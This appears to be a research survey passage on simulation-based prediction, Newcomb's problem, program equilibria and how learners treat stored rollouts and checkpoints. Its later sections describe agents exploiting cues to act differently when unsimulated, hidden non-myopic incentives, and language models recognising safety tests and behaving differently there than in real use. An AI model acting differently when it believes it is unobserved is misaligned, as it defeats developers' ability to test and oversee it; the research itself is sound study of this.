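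In some games, one player can also take several independent samples of the other's program. Suppose player 1 has $3 and can keep it or send it to player 2. Sending doubles it, and player 2 then either keeps all $6 or returns $4. Player 2 submits a program that returns the money, and player 1 submits one that runs player 2's program twice and sends the $3 only if both runs return the money. Both programs halt because player 2's never runs another program. If player 2 switched to returning the money with probability p, player 1 would send the $3 with probability p², and player 2 would average p²(6 − 4p) dollars, which is highest when p is 1. With only one simulation, the average would be p(6 − 4p), and player 2 would do best by returning the money only three quarters of the time. Which outcomes such programs can support in general is still an open question.

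### One simulation that everyone watches

Another way to prevent branching is to simulate all the agents together. Kovarik and colleagues imagine a device that has every agent's code, simulates their interaction, and shows the result to all of them before they act. A trusted third party could operate it, and Kovarik and colleagues suggest that cryptographic tools might let the agents run it jointly.

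A single simulation does not lead the real agents to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose the simulated agents cannot run simulations themselves and choose without seeing anything. The real agents watch the simulated pair, who may cooperate, and then choose. An agent that has watched a simulation knows that it is real and that nobody will respond to its move. Defecting raises its payoff by 1 whatever the other agent does. Both real agents therefore defect whatever they saw, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium outcome. This is like a Prisoner's Dilemma played twice in which only the second round counts toward the payoffs.

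Cooperation becomes possible if the simulated agents also have the device, and so do the agents that they watch. To end the nesting, the device refuses to simulate with a small probability ε:

```
def nested_rounds(policies):
    if random() < epsilon:
        history = []
    else:
        history = nested_rounds(policies)
    moves = [policy(history) for policy in policies]
    return history + [moves]

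def joint_game(policies):
    rounds = nested_rounds(policies)
    return payoffs(rounds[-1])      # only the real moves pay
```

Each time it runs, the function calls itself at most once, however many agents take part, so the number of levels has the same distribution as in the two-player program. At each level, the agents see the full record of the levels below. The programs of Cooper and colleagues can be seen as a rough version of this device that needs no central operator.

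### Why this is a repeated game

As with FairBot and tit-for-tat, the innermost simulation corresponds to the first round of a repeated game, and the real game corresponds to the last round, which is the only one with a payoff. Let p = 1 − ε be the probability of another simulation.

Counting from zero, round t is the last with probability pᵗ(1 − p). Round t has the same weight in an endless repeated game in which players value each round at p times the one before, when the weights are scaled to sum to 1. Any set of policies therefore earns the same average payoffs in both games. Kovarik and colleagues call the games strategically equivalent, and the folk theorem carries over directly for any number of players.

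In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two agents can cooperate unless the record contains a defection, in which case they defect. An agent that defects at some level earns 4 if that level is real. If the level is simulated, the agents above see the defection, and the agent earns 1 in the real game. Cooperating earns 3, so if p is the probability that the level is simulated, defecting gains nothing when 4(1 − p) + p ≤ 3, or p ≥ 1/3. This is the same condition as in the two-player program, which needed an ε of at most 2/3.

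Kovarik and colleagues point out that this cooperation does not require one-boxers. An agent cooperates because others may observe its move and respond, which also gives a causal decision theorist a reason to cooperate.

### What training finds

A learner that credits only the real move would miss that reason and, as before, move towards defection.

Because of this equivalence, a developer can treat the whole nest as one training episode, with the innermost moves first and a single reward at the end. An ordinary policy gradient then credits every move in the episode, including the simulated ones, which adds the terms that the standard estimate leaves out. The learner can discover that defecting at an early level usually lowers its reward against a partner that punishes defection. This doesn't guarantee cooperation, because defection is still the best response to a partner that always defects,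 and two untrained policies may never begin to punish each other.

### Limits on the number of simulations

The chance of another simulation need not be constant. An operator might lose patience, or the agents might have a limited budget. Let pₜ be the probability that the nesting continues after t simulations. The weight of the moves that agents make after watching exactly t nested simulations is the probability that the nesting stops there:

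w₀ = 1 − p₀, and wₜ = p₀ × p₁ × … × pₜ₋₁ × (1 − pₜ).

The formula requires that the nesting eventually stop with probability 1. Two examples with a limit of three simulations show the difference the probabilities make.

| Continuation probabilities | Weight after 0 | After 1 | After 2 | After 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.128 | 0.512 |

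(Kovarik and colleagues print 0.8 four times in the second example, which is one too many for these weights. Four would allow another simulation and give 0.2, 0.16, 0.128, 0.1024 and 0.4096.)

If the device always simulates until it reaches the limit, the real agents watch three simulations and the simulated agents watch fewer. Only the real agents' moves then matter, so the simulations leave the original game unchanged.

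In the second example, an agent that has watched fewer than three simulations might be real or simulated, but it still defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma. An agent that has watched three simulations must be real, so it defects. An agent that has watched two is real with probability 0.2. If it is simulated, the agents above it will defect whatever it does, so it gains nothing by cooperating and defects too. The same reasoning applies to agents that have watched one simulation or none. Without the three-simulation limit, a constant 0.8 probability of being simulated would be more than enough for cooperation.

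The argument works for any finite limit but becomes less persuasive as the limit rises. With a limit of 100 simulations and a continuation probability of 0.8, the nesting reaches the limit about twice in ten billion runs. An agent whose partner cooperates until it sees a defection would gain only about 0.0000000002 on average by defecting there. Agents that ignore gains this small could keep cooperating. Cooper and colleagues rely on a similar hope for shared seeds. A finite seed can produce only finitely many lists, so the nesting has a maximum possible depth, at which a program could safely defect. They expect that long seeds would make this depth hard to find and hardly worth exploiting.

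A limit does less harm in games where the agents still have something to lose in the last round. Suppose the Prisoner's Dilemma has a third option, quitting, and both players get nothing if either quits. In a single game, both taking is still an equilibrium, worth 1 each, but both quitting is now an equilibrium too. The agents can agree to give at every level below the limit, to take at the limit, and to quit from then on if anyone breaks the agreement. In the second example above, an agent that takes after watching two simulations gains 1 with probability 0.2 and loses 1 with probability 0.8, so the agreement holds and each agent averages 1.976 instead of 1. With a limit of 20 simulations, the average rises to about 2.98. Kovarik and colleagues cite a 1985 result by Benoit and Krishna that a version of the folk theorem holds for some finitely repeated games.

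### Unfair and harmful agreements

Folk theorems allow bad outcomes as well as good ones. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, one agent could always give while the other gives only 34 per cent of the time, so that the first averages 1.02 and the second 3.66. If the second agent defects permanently after any refusal, the first would get only 1 by refusing, so it accepts 1.02 when p is close enough to 1. Kovarik and colleagues describe a milder case in which one agent must let the other exploit it whenever the number of nested simulations is divisible by 10.

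Agents can also become trapped in an outcome that is worse for everyone than that of the original game. Suppose each player can either take 1 for itself or destroy 3 of the other's. In a single game, both would take. But in the nested game, the agents could destroy at every second level and take at the others, for an average of about −1 each. If either stopped following this pattern, the other would destroy at every level, leaving it with at most −2. Neither gains by stopping if p is high enough.

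Kovarik and colleagues expect the device to improve matters in practice, because each owner would have to agree to use it and would do so only if they expected to gain. This seems a reasonable safeguard against the destructive outcome but a weak one against the unfair agreement, since an owner who gets 1.02 still does better than under mutual defection.

In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld says he has very mixed feelings about these theorems, though he thinks many game theorists see them as good news. Filan adds that the more equilibria there are, the less likely the players are to settle on the same one. Oesterheld thinks shared random numbers may help a little, because they let the players compromise by mixing agreements. He also suggests giving agents less information about each other. In related work on agents that learn only how similar they are, only good equilibria remain in some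 results.

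## Stored rollouts used as predictions

The remedies so far run the policy again for every forecast. A predictor can instead return a cached rollout, which is an action recorded from an earlier run of the policy. Looking up the action takes almost no time, however long the policy took to choose it, and starts no further simulations. But the recorded action may come from a different time than the action it forecasts, and this changes what the agent gains by one-boxing.

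### What the environment can store

The environment can use a single draw from the policy as both the forecast and the action in an episode, meaning one complete play of the problem. It runs the policy once, fills the opaque box according to the sampled action, then carries out that action. The forecast is always correct, and ordinary training favours one-boxing, as with any shared draw. But the agent can't see the forecast before choosing, because the environment fills the box only after the policy has chosen.

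The environment can also use the agent's action from an earlier episode as its prediction. With a lag of ten episodes, the opaque box is full if the agent one-boxed ten episodes ago. The agent's current action has no effect on the current box, but it determines whether the box is full ten episodes later.

Finally, the environment can store an earlier version of the policy, called a checkpoint, and run it on the current observation. Because this simulates the old policy instead of looking up an action in a list of past ones, it can respond to situations that the agent has never met.

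| What the predictor uses | What one-boxing now affects | Where a learner credited only within the episode moves |
|---|---|---|
| The same draw | The current box | One-boxing |
| The action from k episodes ago | The box k episodes later | Two-boxing |
| An earlier checkpoint | No box directly | Two-boxing |

### A store that is still empty

Storing results does not end the regress if the first result depends on itself. Here is a predictor that runs the policy only when it has no stored answer:

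```
store = {}

def predictor(policy, observation):
    if observation not in store:
        store[observation] = policy(observation)
    return store[observation]
```

If the policy never calls the predictor, the predictor runs the policy on the first request and looks up the stored answer on later ones. If the policy does call the predictor, it makes a second request while the first run is still in progress. The predictor stores an answer only after the policy returns, so it finds the store empty and runs the policy again. That run makes another request, and the regress continues.

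The predictor could mark the entry as unfinished before it runs the policy. A nested call would then detect the loop but would still need a default to return. The forecast is the same as with a depth limit of one, so a contrarian facing a one-boxing default gets nothing.

Checkpoints have the same problem. If a checkpoint calls the predictor, the environment needs an even older checkpoint to answer the call. The chain can go back to the start of training, where the environment again needs a default.

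### One level of simulation per episode

Once the store has an entry, the environment can update it after every episode:

```
forecast = default
for episode in range(number_of_episodes):
    opaque = 1000000 if forecast == "one-box" else 0
    action = policy(forecast)
    pay(action, opaque)
    forecast = action
```

If aₜ is the action in episode t, then a₀ = default and aₜ = π(aₜ₋₁). This is the rule for the depth-limited predictor, with the episode number in place of the depth. For a fixed deterministic policy, episode 100 gives the same result as a simulation of depth 99, but the environment runs the policy only once per episode.

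With a store, the agent actually plays the repeated game that Cooper and colleagues' programs only simulate, and every round pays. The contrarian therefore no longer gains an advantage from a badly chosen depth. With a one-boxing default, it earns $1,001,000 in the first episode and nothing in the second, and continues to alternate, for an average of $500,500. A policy that copies the forecast still repeats the default forever.

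### One-boxing as an investment

Suppose the box in episode t depends on the action in episode t − k. One-boxing then costs the agent $1,000 now and brings it $1,000,000 k episodes later. If a learner values each episode at g times the one before, one-boxing is worthwhile when

1,000,000 × gᵏ > 1,000, or gᵏ > 0.001.

| Discount g | Longest lag at which one-boxing pays |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9 episodes |
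| 0.9 | 65 episodes |
| 0.99 | 687 episodes |
| 0.999 | 6,904 episodes |

The incentive to one-box lasts longer if the environment averages over many stored actions. Suppose it fills the box with $1,000,000 times the share of the last m actions that were one-boxing. Each one-boxing action then adds $1,000,000/m to each of the next m boxes. At g = 0.99, these additions are worth more than $1,000 in total for any m up to about 99,000. A majority rule works less well. If the box is full whenever most of the last 100 actions were one-boxing, an agent can one-box in 51 of every 100 episodes, in a repeating pattern, to keep the box full and average $1,000,490.

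If the agent knows when training will end, it should two-box in the last k episodes, since those actions affect no box it will open. Unlike a known last round in the Prisoner's Dilemma, this doesn't remove the reason to one-box earlier, because only the recorded action determines whether a box is filled. One-boxing k episodes before the end still fills the last box, whatever the agent does in the last episode.

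Standard training usually applies its discount to steps within an episode and gives an action no credit for rewards in later episodes. Under this training, two-boxing earns the learner $1,000 more in every episode. If the learner switches from one-boxing to two-boxing, it earns $1,001,000 an episode for k episodes, while the predictions still come from its stored one-boxing actions, and $1,000 an episode after that. With a lag of 500, a developer would see slightly higher reward for 500 episodes before it dropped sharply.

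The developer can treat a long run of episodes as a single episode so that the learner gets credit for the later box. But if the agent then one-boxes, this is no evidence that it would one-box against a fresh simulation, because its action causes the later box to be full, as in an ordinary investment, and a causal decision theorist would one-box too.

### Experiments with an agent's own last action

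In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) used small learners to test whether learners find such an investment when their designers intend them to ignore it. They were concerned about systems such as news recommenders, which can improve their accuracy by changing their users instead of predicting them better. They call a change that a learner causes in its own data an auto-induced distributional shift. In their terms, an incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve performance. The incentive is revealed to a learner if, given enough capacity and training, the learner would learn the behaviour more often than chance. Otherwise, it is hidden from that learner.

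In one test, an agent plays a Prisoner's Dilemma against its own previous action, so the store has a lag of one action. The rewards are as follows.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 1/2 | 0 |

Cooperating gives 1/2 less reward now than defecting but adds 1 to the next reward. An agent that always cooperates averages 0, compared with −1/2 for one that always defects. The agent observes nothing, and its policy is a single number that sets its probability of defecting. Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor to zero, so the agent was supposed to maximize only its present reward, and it passed the test if it defected.

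Agents trained with REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm, almost always passed. The results changed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, an outer loop that trains many learners in parallel and, after every T steps, replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. They tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000. When the population was large and T was small, the agents often learned to cooperate, although the individual learners still ignored the future.

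*Non-myopia stories* explains the general mechanism with an example of 100 stamp-collecting agents. Gradient descent updates each agent every 10 days, and every 50 days an outer loop replaces the worst 50 with copies of the best 50. Gradient descent rewards only what helps within an episode, but the outer loop can also select behaviour that helps later.

This can't be the whole explanation, because population-based training produced cooperation even when T was 1 and the outer loop compared only single rewards. Krueger and colleagues illustrate this with five learners that all cooperate and earn 0. One switches to defecting and earns 1/2, so the outer loop copies it over another learner. At the next step, the copy earns 1/2 because the learner it replaced had cooperated, while the original defector earns −1/2. The outer loop then overwrites the original with the copy. If the example continues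 for one more step, both defectors earn −1/2, less than the three cooperators, and the outer loop begins to replace them. Selection favours cooperation here because a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated at the previous step.

To separate the two mechanisms, Krueger and colleagues replaced the outer loop with another REINFORCE learner that maximised the total reward over T steps. This produced cooperation only when T was greater than 1, as expected if the longer period was the cause.

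Another experiment tested Q-learning without an outer loop. The learner averaged its past rewards for each action and experimented 10 per cent of the time. It cooperated most of the time in 10 of 30 runs.

To see how averaging can have this effect, suppose a learner spends half its time in stretches where it cooperates 95 per cent of the time, and half in stretches where it defects 95 per cent of the time. Within each stretch, defecting earns 1/2 more than cooperating. Averaged over the whole history, however, cooperating earns −0.095 and defecting earns −0.405, because most of the learner's cooperation happens in stretches where its previous action was also cooperative. The long-run average happens to compare periods in which the policy differed.

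The Q-learning result is fragile. Krueger and colleagues had to give each learner an artificial memory of a bad result from defecting and start it as if it had just cooperated. Learners without this setup always learned to defect. The cooperation persisted in runs of 50,000 steps, but they did not prove that it would last forever. The theorem by Bell and colleagues that rules out some permanent mixtures does not apply here, because it assumes that the learner experiments less over time.

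As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues rotated the learners through separate copies of the environment, so that one learner's cooperation benefited the next learner to arrive. This context swapping made all 30 Q-learners pass. With population-based training, it reduced cooperation nearly to the baseline, though with 10 learners and T = 1, the learners still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time. The remedy depends on the learners being separate, because if they all shared one set of weights, the benefit would return to the same policy.

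Context swapping did not work in a simulated news service. Population-based training with 20 recommenders improved accuracy faster there, but it also changed the users' interests and the mix of users faster, and swapping had no significant effect on these changes.

These results have the opposite meaning for a designer who wants the agent to one-box, because that designer wants the agent to fail the test. They suggest that selecting among several learners could reward one-boxing where an ordinary policy gradient does not.

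*Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test*, by one of the paper's authors, proposes training a language model on the same Prisoner's Dilemma with credit only for the present reward. The author would regard cooperation as fairly strong evidence that the model was malign, but warns that a capable model might recognise the test because its training data probably include the paper. A reply suggests that the model might cooperate only because it is imitating an agent that plans ahead. The proposal reports no results.

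### When the policy changes faster than the store

A stored action reflects the policy that produced it, which training may since have changed. Suppose the probability of one-boxing falls steadily from 90 to 10 per cent over 100 episodes, and the environment predicts using the action stored 50 episodes earlier. At the end, it fills the box according to a policy that one-boxed half the time. The agent then averages $500,900, compared with $100,900 against a fresh simulation. If the policy were moving towards one-boxing instead, the agent would earn less than it would against a fresh simulation.

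This can mislead a developer who compares whole policies by their average reward. Suppose the developer alternates between trials of a one-boxing policy and a two-boxing policy, each lasting m episodes. The one-boxer begins with k empty boxes that the two-boxer's actions left behind, and the two-boxer begins with k full ones. Their totals, for m of at least k, are

one-boxing: 1,000,000 × (m − k)

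two-boxing: 1,001,000 × k + 1,000 × (m − k).

One-boxing has the higher total only when the trial length m is more than about 2.002 times the lag k. The developer can also discard the first k episodes of each trial.

Bell and colleagues describe a similar mistake with self-driving cars, where other drivers' memories act as the store. A developer could test careful and aggressive driving styles by choosing one at random each day. Other drivers would not know which style the car was using, so they would treat it the same either way, and the trial would probably favour careful driving. But if a whole fleet always drove carefully, other drivers would learn this and start cutting the cars off, so journeys would take much longer and some of the safety benefit would disappear.

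A predictor can also fit a model to the agent's stored actions instead of looking up a single one. If the agent reacts to the model's forecasts, the model will go out of date. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) surveys research on this problem, in which deploying a predictive model changes the data it has to predict. Retraining fits the model to the new data, but deploying the retrained model changes the data again. With a simple lag of k episodes, the forecasts catch up k episodes after the agent's policy stops changing.

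### An agent that recognises recorded episodes

An agent can exploit an environment that stores only some episodes if it can tell which ones are stored. Suppose the environment records one episode in ten and fills the opaque box in each episode according to the latest recorded action. An agent that recognises the recorded episodes, perhaps from an extra line in the observation, can one-box in those and two-box in the rest. Because every recorded action is then one-boxing, the opaque box is always full and the agent averages $1,000,900 per episode, but the environment's predictions are right only one time in ten.

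Two-boxing pays only if the probability that the environment is recording is below 1 in 10,000, because it gains the agent $1,000, while each recorded action decides the contents of ten boxes on average, worth $10,000,000 in total if the agent doesn't discount the future. The designer can remove any clue about whether an episode is recorded by waiting until the agent has acted and then choosing at random whether to record it. A learner credited only within the episode would not learn to two-box only when unrecorded, because it gains $1,000 by two-boxing either way.

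### Checkpoints as predictors and opponents

If the predictor uses a checkpoint of the policy, recognising recorded episodes doesn't help the agent, because the environment stores the policy's weights rather than its actions. One-boxing now can affect a later box only by changing how training updates those weights.

As long as the checkpoint stays the same, the current policy has no influence on the forecast, so the ordinary policy gradient omits no effect and its slope of −1,000 is correct for the problem the learner faces. Even a method that evaluates whole policies would favour two-boxing, unless each evaluation lasted long enough for the new policy to become the checkpoint. Suppose the first checkpoint always one-boxes. The learner switches to two-boxing and earns $1,001,000 each time until the environment saves a new checkpoint, after which it earns $1,000 each time.

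Recent work on checkpoints mostly uses them as opponents in games. *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (2026) keeps a pool of past policies and draws one at the start of each episode, picking the latest with a set probability and otherwise choosing uniformly among the older ones. A fixed opponent turns the game into an ordinary single-agent decision problem, whereas a copy of the current policy would change with every update. Using a pool like this as the predictor in Newcomb's problem would slow the collapse. If the latest checkpoint two-boxed, all the older ones one-boxed, and the latest were drawn half the time, a two-boxing agent would still average $501,000.

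It is less clear how old the opponents should be. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that an agent trained against one frozen opponent can overfit to it and forget how to beat earlier versions. Training against the whole history wastes time on opponents that are too weak or too strong, so some methods choose the more challenging ones more often. A Newcomb predictor can't select checkpoints this way, because checkpoints chosen for their difficulty would no longer predict the agent's behavior.

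In the card game Big 2, *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026) found that training against the current policy worked slightly better than training against checkpoints. Older checkpoints made mistakes that the agent had already learned to exploit, though the paper suggests that their variety might help in longer training. *MARSHAL* (2025) found that language models trained against fixed expert opponents overfitted, and one trained on a simple form of poker did much worse at games other than poker.

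These games differ from Newcomb's problem because the designers want an agent that wins, so learning the best reply to an old policy is useful. The Prisoner's Dilemma is closer to Newcomb's problem. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents on a 100-round version. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against simple random strategies that reacted only to the previous round, without knowing which kind of opponent it faced. These agents learned to cooperate with each other, but agents that trained only against another learner, or received information identifying their opponent, ended up defecting. They defected even though cooperation could increase their reward in later rounds of the same game, so training could credit cooperation for it.

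Other agents can still influence an agent whose weights are frozen. Weis and colleagues froze an agent that had learned to adapt to its opponent during a game, then trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to exploit this adaptation and pushed the frozen agent into cooperating on unfair terms. A checkpoint that reads an episode's history before making a forecast might be open to similar manipulation.

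One method trains a neural network on stored rollouts to predict the observations, rewards and actions in a game, including the agent's own actions. The agent uses this network to simulate possible continuations and shifts its choices towards the actions that turn out best. After each batch of games, the network trains again on all the games recorded so far. The method draws on *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), which describes an idealised predictor that avoids the infinite regress because it can reason consistently about a world containing agents that use the same predictor. The practical version avoids the regress by learning from completed games, so its predictions of the agent's own actions lag behind each improvement in the policy.

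## Whether a simulated copy can tell that it is simulated

Even an exact copy of an agent's policy predicts the real agent reliably only if it receives the same inputs. A visible depth counter violates this condition, as does any other detail that appears more often in real runs than in simulated ones.

### What a leak is worth

Suppose the Newcomb environment simulates the policy once, and a cue appears in a fraction r of real runs but never in a simulation. Consider a policy that two-boxes when it sees the cue and one-boxes otherwise. Its copy never sees the cue, so the opaque box is always full, and the average payoff is

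1,000,000 + 1,000r.

Any r above zero makes this policy more profitable than always one-boxing. If r is 0.01, the gain averages only $10 per run and the predictor is still right 99 per cent of the time, so a designer who monitored accuracy might not notice.

Most cues are less reliable. Let h be the probability that the cue appears in a real run and f the probability that it appears in a simulated one. Two-boxing on the cue now earns

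1,000,000(1 − f) + 1,000h,

which exceeds $1,000,000 only if h is more than 1,000 times f. A designer who can't remove a cue can therefore add it to some of the simulations. Even if the cue appears in every real run, showing it in slightly more than one simulation in a thousand makes the policy unprofitable.

Smaller stakes make a weak cue more useful. Suppose the other player's program in a Prisoner's Dilemma simulates the agent and plays the same move. An agent that takes when it sees the cue and gives otherwise earns 3(1 − f) + h. Always giving earns 3, so following the cue is better if h is more than three times f.

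Training can produce these policies. Duplicating the random state made ordinary training favour one-boxing in the plain Newcomb environment, and it still does so in runs without the cue. But once the copies almost always one-box, the opaque box is full whatever the real agent does after seeing the cue, and two-boxing then brings $1,000 more. The learner therefore moves towards exploiting the leak, by one-boxing without the cue and two-boxing with it.

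### What an agent should believe about its level

An agent without a cue can still estimate how likely it is to be real. In the joint simulations that Kovarik and colleagues study, each agent sees how many levels are below it but not how many are above. Let p be the probability that the device runs another simulation, and let D be the total number of levels, including the real one. D is at least k with probability pᵏ⁻¹, and exactly k with probability pᵏ⁻¹(1 − p).

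An agent that has watched m simulations knows that D is at least m + 1. If the agent is n levels below reality, D is n + m + 1. The probability of this, given what the agent has seen, is

pⁿ⁺ᵐ(1 − p) / pᵐ = pⁿ(1 − p).

Since m cancels out, an agent that has watched 500 simulations has the same beliefs about its level as one that has watched none. If p is 0.99, the agent has a 1 per cent chance of being real and is on average 99 levels down. The probability it assigns to being exactly n levels down is the same as the probability that a player in a repeated game, which continues with probability p after each round, assigns to exactly n further rounds. The agent therefore weighs the later effects of its move as that player would.

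### Why most rules agree here

Philosophers disagree about how to assign such probabilities. Their standard example is Sleeping Beauty, who wakes once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and forgets the first waking before the second. Thirders say that on waking she should give heads a probability of one third, because only one of the three possible wakings follows heads. Halfers say she should keep the original probability of one half.

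The dispute over Sleeping Beauty arises because she can face the same evidence twice in one run of the experiment, which game theorists call absentmindedness. With the joint-simulation device, an agent that has to choose does not face the same evidence twice, because only one level in any run has exactly m simulations below it. Thirders and double halfers, the main group of halfers, then both get pⁿ(1 − p).

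Kovarik and colleagues mention one exception, single halfing, which favours possibilities in which the agent acts fewer times. They point out that it gives strange answers even in ordinary repeated games. If a fair coin decides whether a game lasts one round or two, an agent who uses single halfing will think, during the first round, that the chance of a second is only one third.

The rules can disagree when agents cannot see the levels below them. Suppose the predictor stops at each level with probability epsilon = 0.01 and defaults to a forecast of one-boxing. A policy that always one-boxes then receives the same forecast at every level. A run contains 100 instances of the policy on average, and one of them is real, so a thirder puts the chance of being real at 1 per cent. A double halfer keeps the original probability of each run length and divides it evenly among the instances in that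 run, which gives about 4.7 per cent. The payoffs calculated earlier for this predictor do not depend on which rule is right, because they compare whole policies from the outside.

### Dr. Evil and his duplicate

In *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, Elga imagines a villain in an impregnable base on the moon who is about to destroy the Earth. A group of philosophers tells him, in a message he knows to be true, that they have created a duplicate of him in a replica of the base. The duplicate's experiences are indistinguishable from his own, and the philosophers will torture the duplicate unless the duplicate surrenders. Elga argues that Dr. Evil should be as confident that he is the duplicate as that he is the original, and should therefore surrender.

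The argument for equal confidence starts with a case in which researchers toss a coin with a 10 per cent chance of heads while a man named Al sleeps, and duplicate him whatever the result. In a variant, they let only Al wake if the coin lands heads, and only the duplicate if it lands tails. Elga claims that whoever wakes has learned nothing about the coin and should still be 10 per cent confident of heads. In the original case, someone who learned that they were either Al after heads or the duplicate after tails should therefore also be 10 per cent confident of heads. So should someone who learned that they were Al, because the researchers make the duplicate either way. Both can be true only if "Al after tails" and "the duplicate after tails" are equally likely, and the same then follows for heads.

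Marcoci (2018), in *Monty Hall saves Dr. Evil*, compares this reasoning to the mistake of Monty Hall contestants who keep their first door after the host opens a losing one, even though switching would double their chance of winning. Weatherson (2005), in *Should we respond to evil with indifference?*, objects that principles of equal confidence usually confuse risk, where the probabilities are known, with uncertainty, where they are not. Elga is also uneasy about the conclusion, because Dr. Evil could protect himself by making hundreds of duplicates in advance and arranging to torture any that surrendered, and the philosophers could respond with thousands of their own.

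Kovarik and colleagues note that the threat fails against an agent that cares only about the real world, even if that agent is in a simulation. They consider this the natural case for AI, since a designer would usually want results in the real world.

In Newcomb's problem, caring only about real outcomes has the opposite effect. Suppose such an agent thinks it is the copy with probability c. If it is the copy, one-boxing puts $1,000,000 in the real box. If it is real, two-boxing adds $1,000. One-boxing is better when

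1,000,000c > 1,000(1 − c),

or when c is above about 0.1 per cent. This reasoning uses only what each act causes, so a causal decision theorist could accept it. An agent that cares only about what happens to itself has no reason to fill a box for another instance, so it takes both. Dr. Evil surrenders because he cares about himself, whereas this agent one-boxes because it doesn't.

One-boxing is worthwhile if the agent's probability of being the copy is above 0.1 per cent, so the agent does not need Elga's principle here. A cue can push the probability below that level. An agent that starts at even odds and then sees the cue should assign probability f/(f + h) to being the copy. One-boxing stops being worthwhile when h exceeds 1,000f, the same threshold as in the calculation from the outside.

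### Could a copy always tell?

Kovarik and colleagues consider two objections to the assumption that agents can't distinguish a simulation from reality. One is that an indistinguishable simulation is impossible in principle, for example because simulated consciousness may not be real consciousness and an agent may be able to tell which it has.

They reply that an AI agent perceives its environment only through a stream of bits, which a simulation can in principle reproduce exactly. Developers already test many simple agents that can't tell testing from deployment. Even if a conscious, human-level AI could always tell that it was simulated, simpler agents might not be able to. They suggest asking instead whether some agent is advanced enough for a given task but simple enough to simulate convincingly.

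The other, practical objection is that a capable agent might always find some experiment that reveals the simulation. Kovarik and colleagues take this more seriously, but describe a case where they are confident the objection fails. Alice and Bob each want to give more to a charity if the other does too. They authorise Cecile, whom both trust, to donate up to $100,000 for each of them. Alice and Bob each submit a program that reads the numbers from the nested simulations and returns an amount. Cecile runs the joint simulation and donates what the real, outermost programs return. The programs receive only those numbers, so they can't tell whether they are real unless Cecile's computer has a flaw, such as a security hole that gives them extra information.

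If the agents had to send the money from their owners' online bank accounts, Cecile would need convincing replicas of the banking systems. Kovarik and colleagues expect the difficulty of simulation to rise sharply as the agent interacts more with the outside world. It probably also depends on how actively the agent tries to find out whether it is real.

The plain Newcomb environment resembles the donation example, because the policy reads one line of text and returns one action. If the agent browsed the web before choosing, the environment would have to show the copy the same pages, including pages that the real agent has not yet requested.

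### Testing against a stand-in

A simulated copy can also tell that it is simulated if it faces the wrong opponent. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* describes a program that avoids nested simulations by testing how its opponent treats a stand-in that always cooperates. If the opponent cooperates with the stand-in, the program cooperates with the opponent.

*A failed solution to open-source game theory* also describes an opponent that defeats this test. The opponent runs whatever program it faces, but without giving that program an opponent. The stand-in still returns an answer, since it ignores its opponent, and the opponent cooperates with it. The testing program crashes because it has no opponent to test, and the opponent defects. With the payoffs used here, the opponent gets 4 and the testing program gets 0.

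Fixing this one weakness would not help, because an opponent that can see whom it is playing can always distinguish a naive stand-in from the real player. FairBot avoids the problem by running its opponent against FairBot itself.

### How well language models recognise tests

Safety tests of language models rely on a similar assumption, since developers use a model's behaviour in a test to predict its behaviour in use. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. This awareness makes the developers' prediction wrong only if the model acts on it. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) separates acting on this awareness from having it and from stating it.

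In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models whether transcripts came from tests or from ordinary use, using 413 test transcripts and 333 from use. The models' AUROC scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. AUROC is the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random transcript from use, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model tested scored higher than the company's other tested models.

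Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper bound, because a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. This assumes that the models answer honestly, which nobody has tested. How test-like a transcript seemed also depended on which model wrote it, which is an irrelevant clue. A predictor that runs a copy of the agent would not add this clue, because the same policy writes both the simulated and the real transcripts.

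Even an AUROC of 0.89 reflects a much weaker cue than Newcomb's problem requires. If a model's impressions of real and simulated runs followed two bell curves of equal width, only about one real run in a thousand would look at least 1,000 times more likely to be real than simulated. An agent that two-boxed only in those runs would gain less than a dollar per run on average. But an AUROC describes typical cases, and a single telltale detail could be much stronger evidence than the bell curves imply.

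The rate at which models mention being tested without prompting is a lower bound on how often they recognise it. Li and colleagues report that models that don't reason in text mention being tested in under 1 per cent of cases, but don't obviously behave as though they were unaware. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a simple classifier reading the internal activity of six models could distinguish test prompts from deployment prompts in all six, with an AUROC above 0.7.

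### From recognition to behaviour

Hsu and Arnesen's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026) compared how six models behaved in safety tests and in comparable situations from real use. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the tests checked whether models respected warnings, and the real cases came from records of OpenAI's coding tool Codex. In 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of the tests and 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of the real cases, the models' reasoning included a statement that they were being evaluated.

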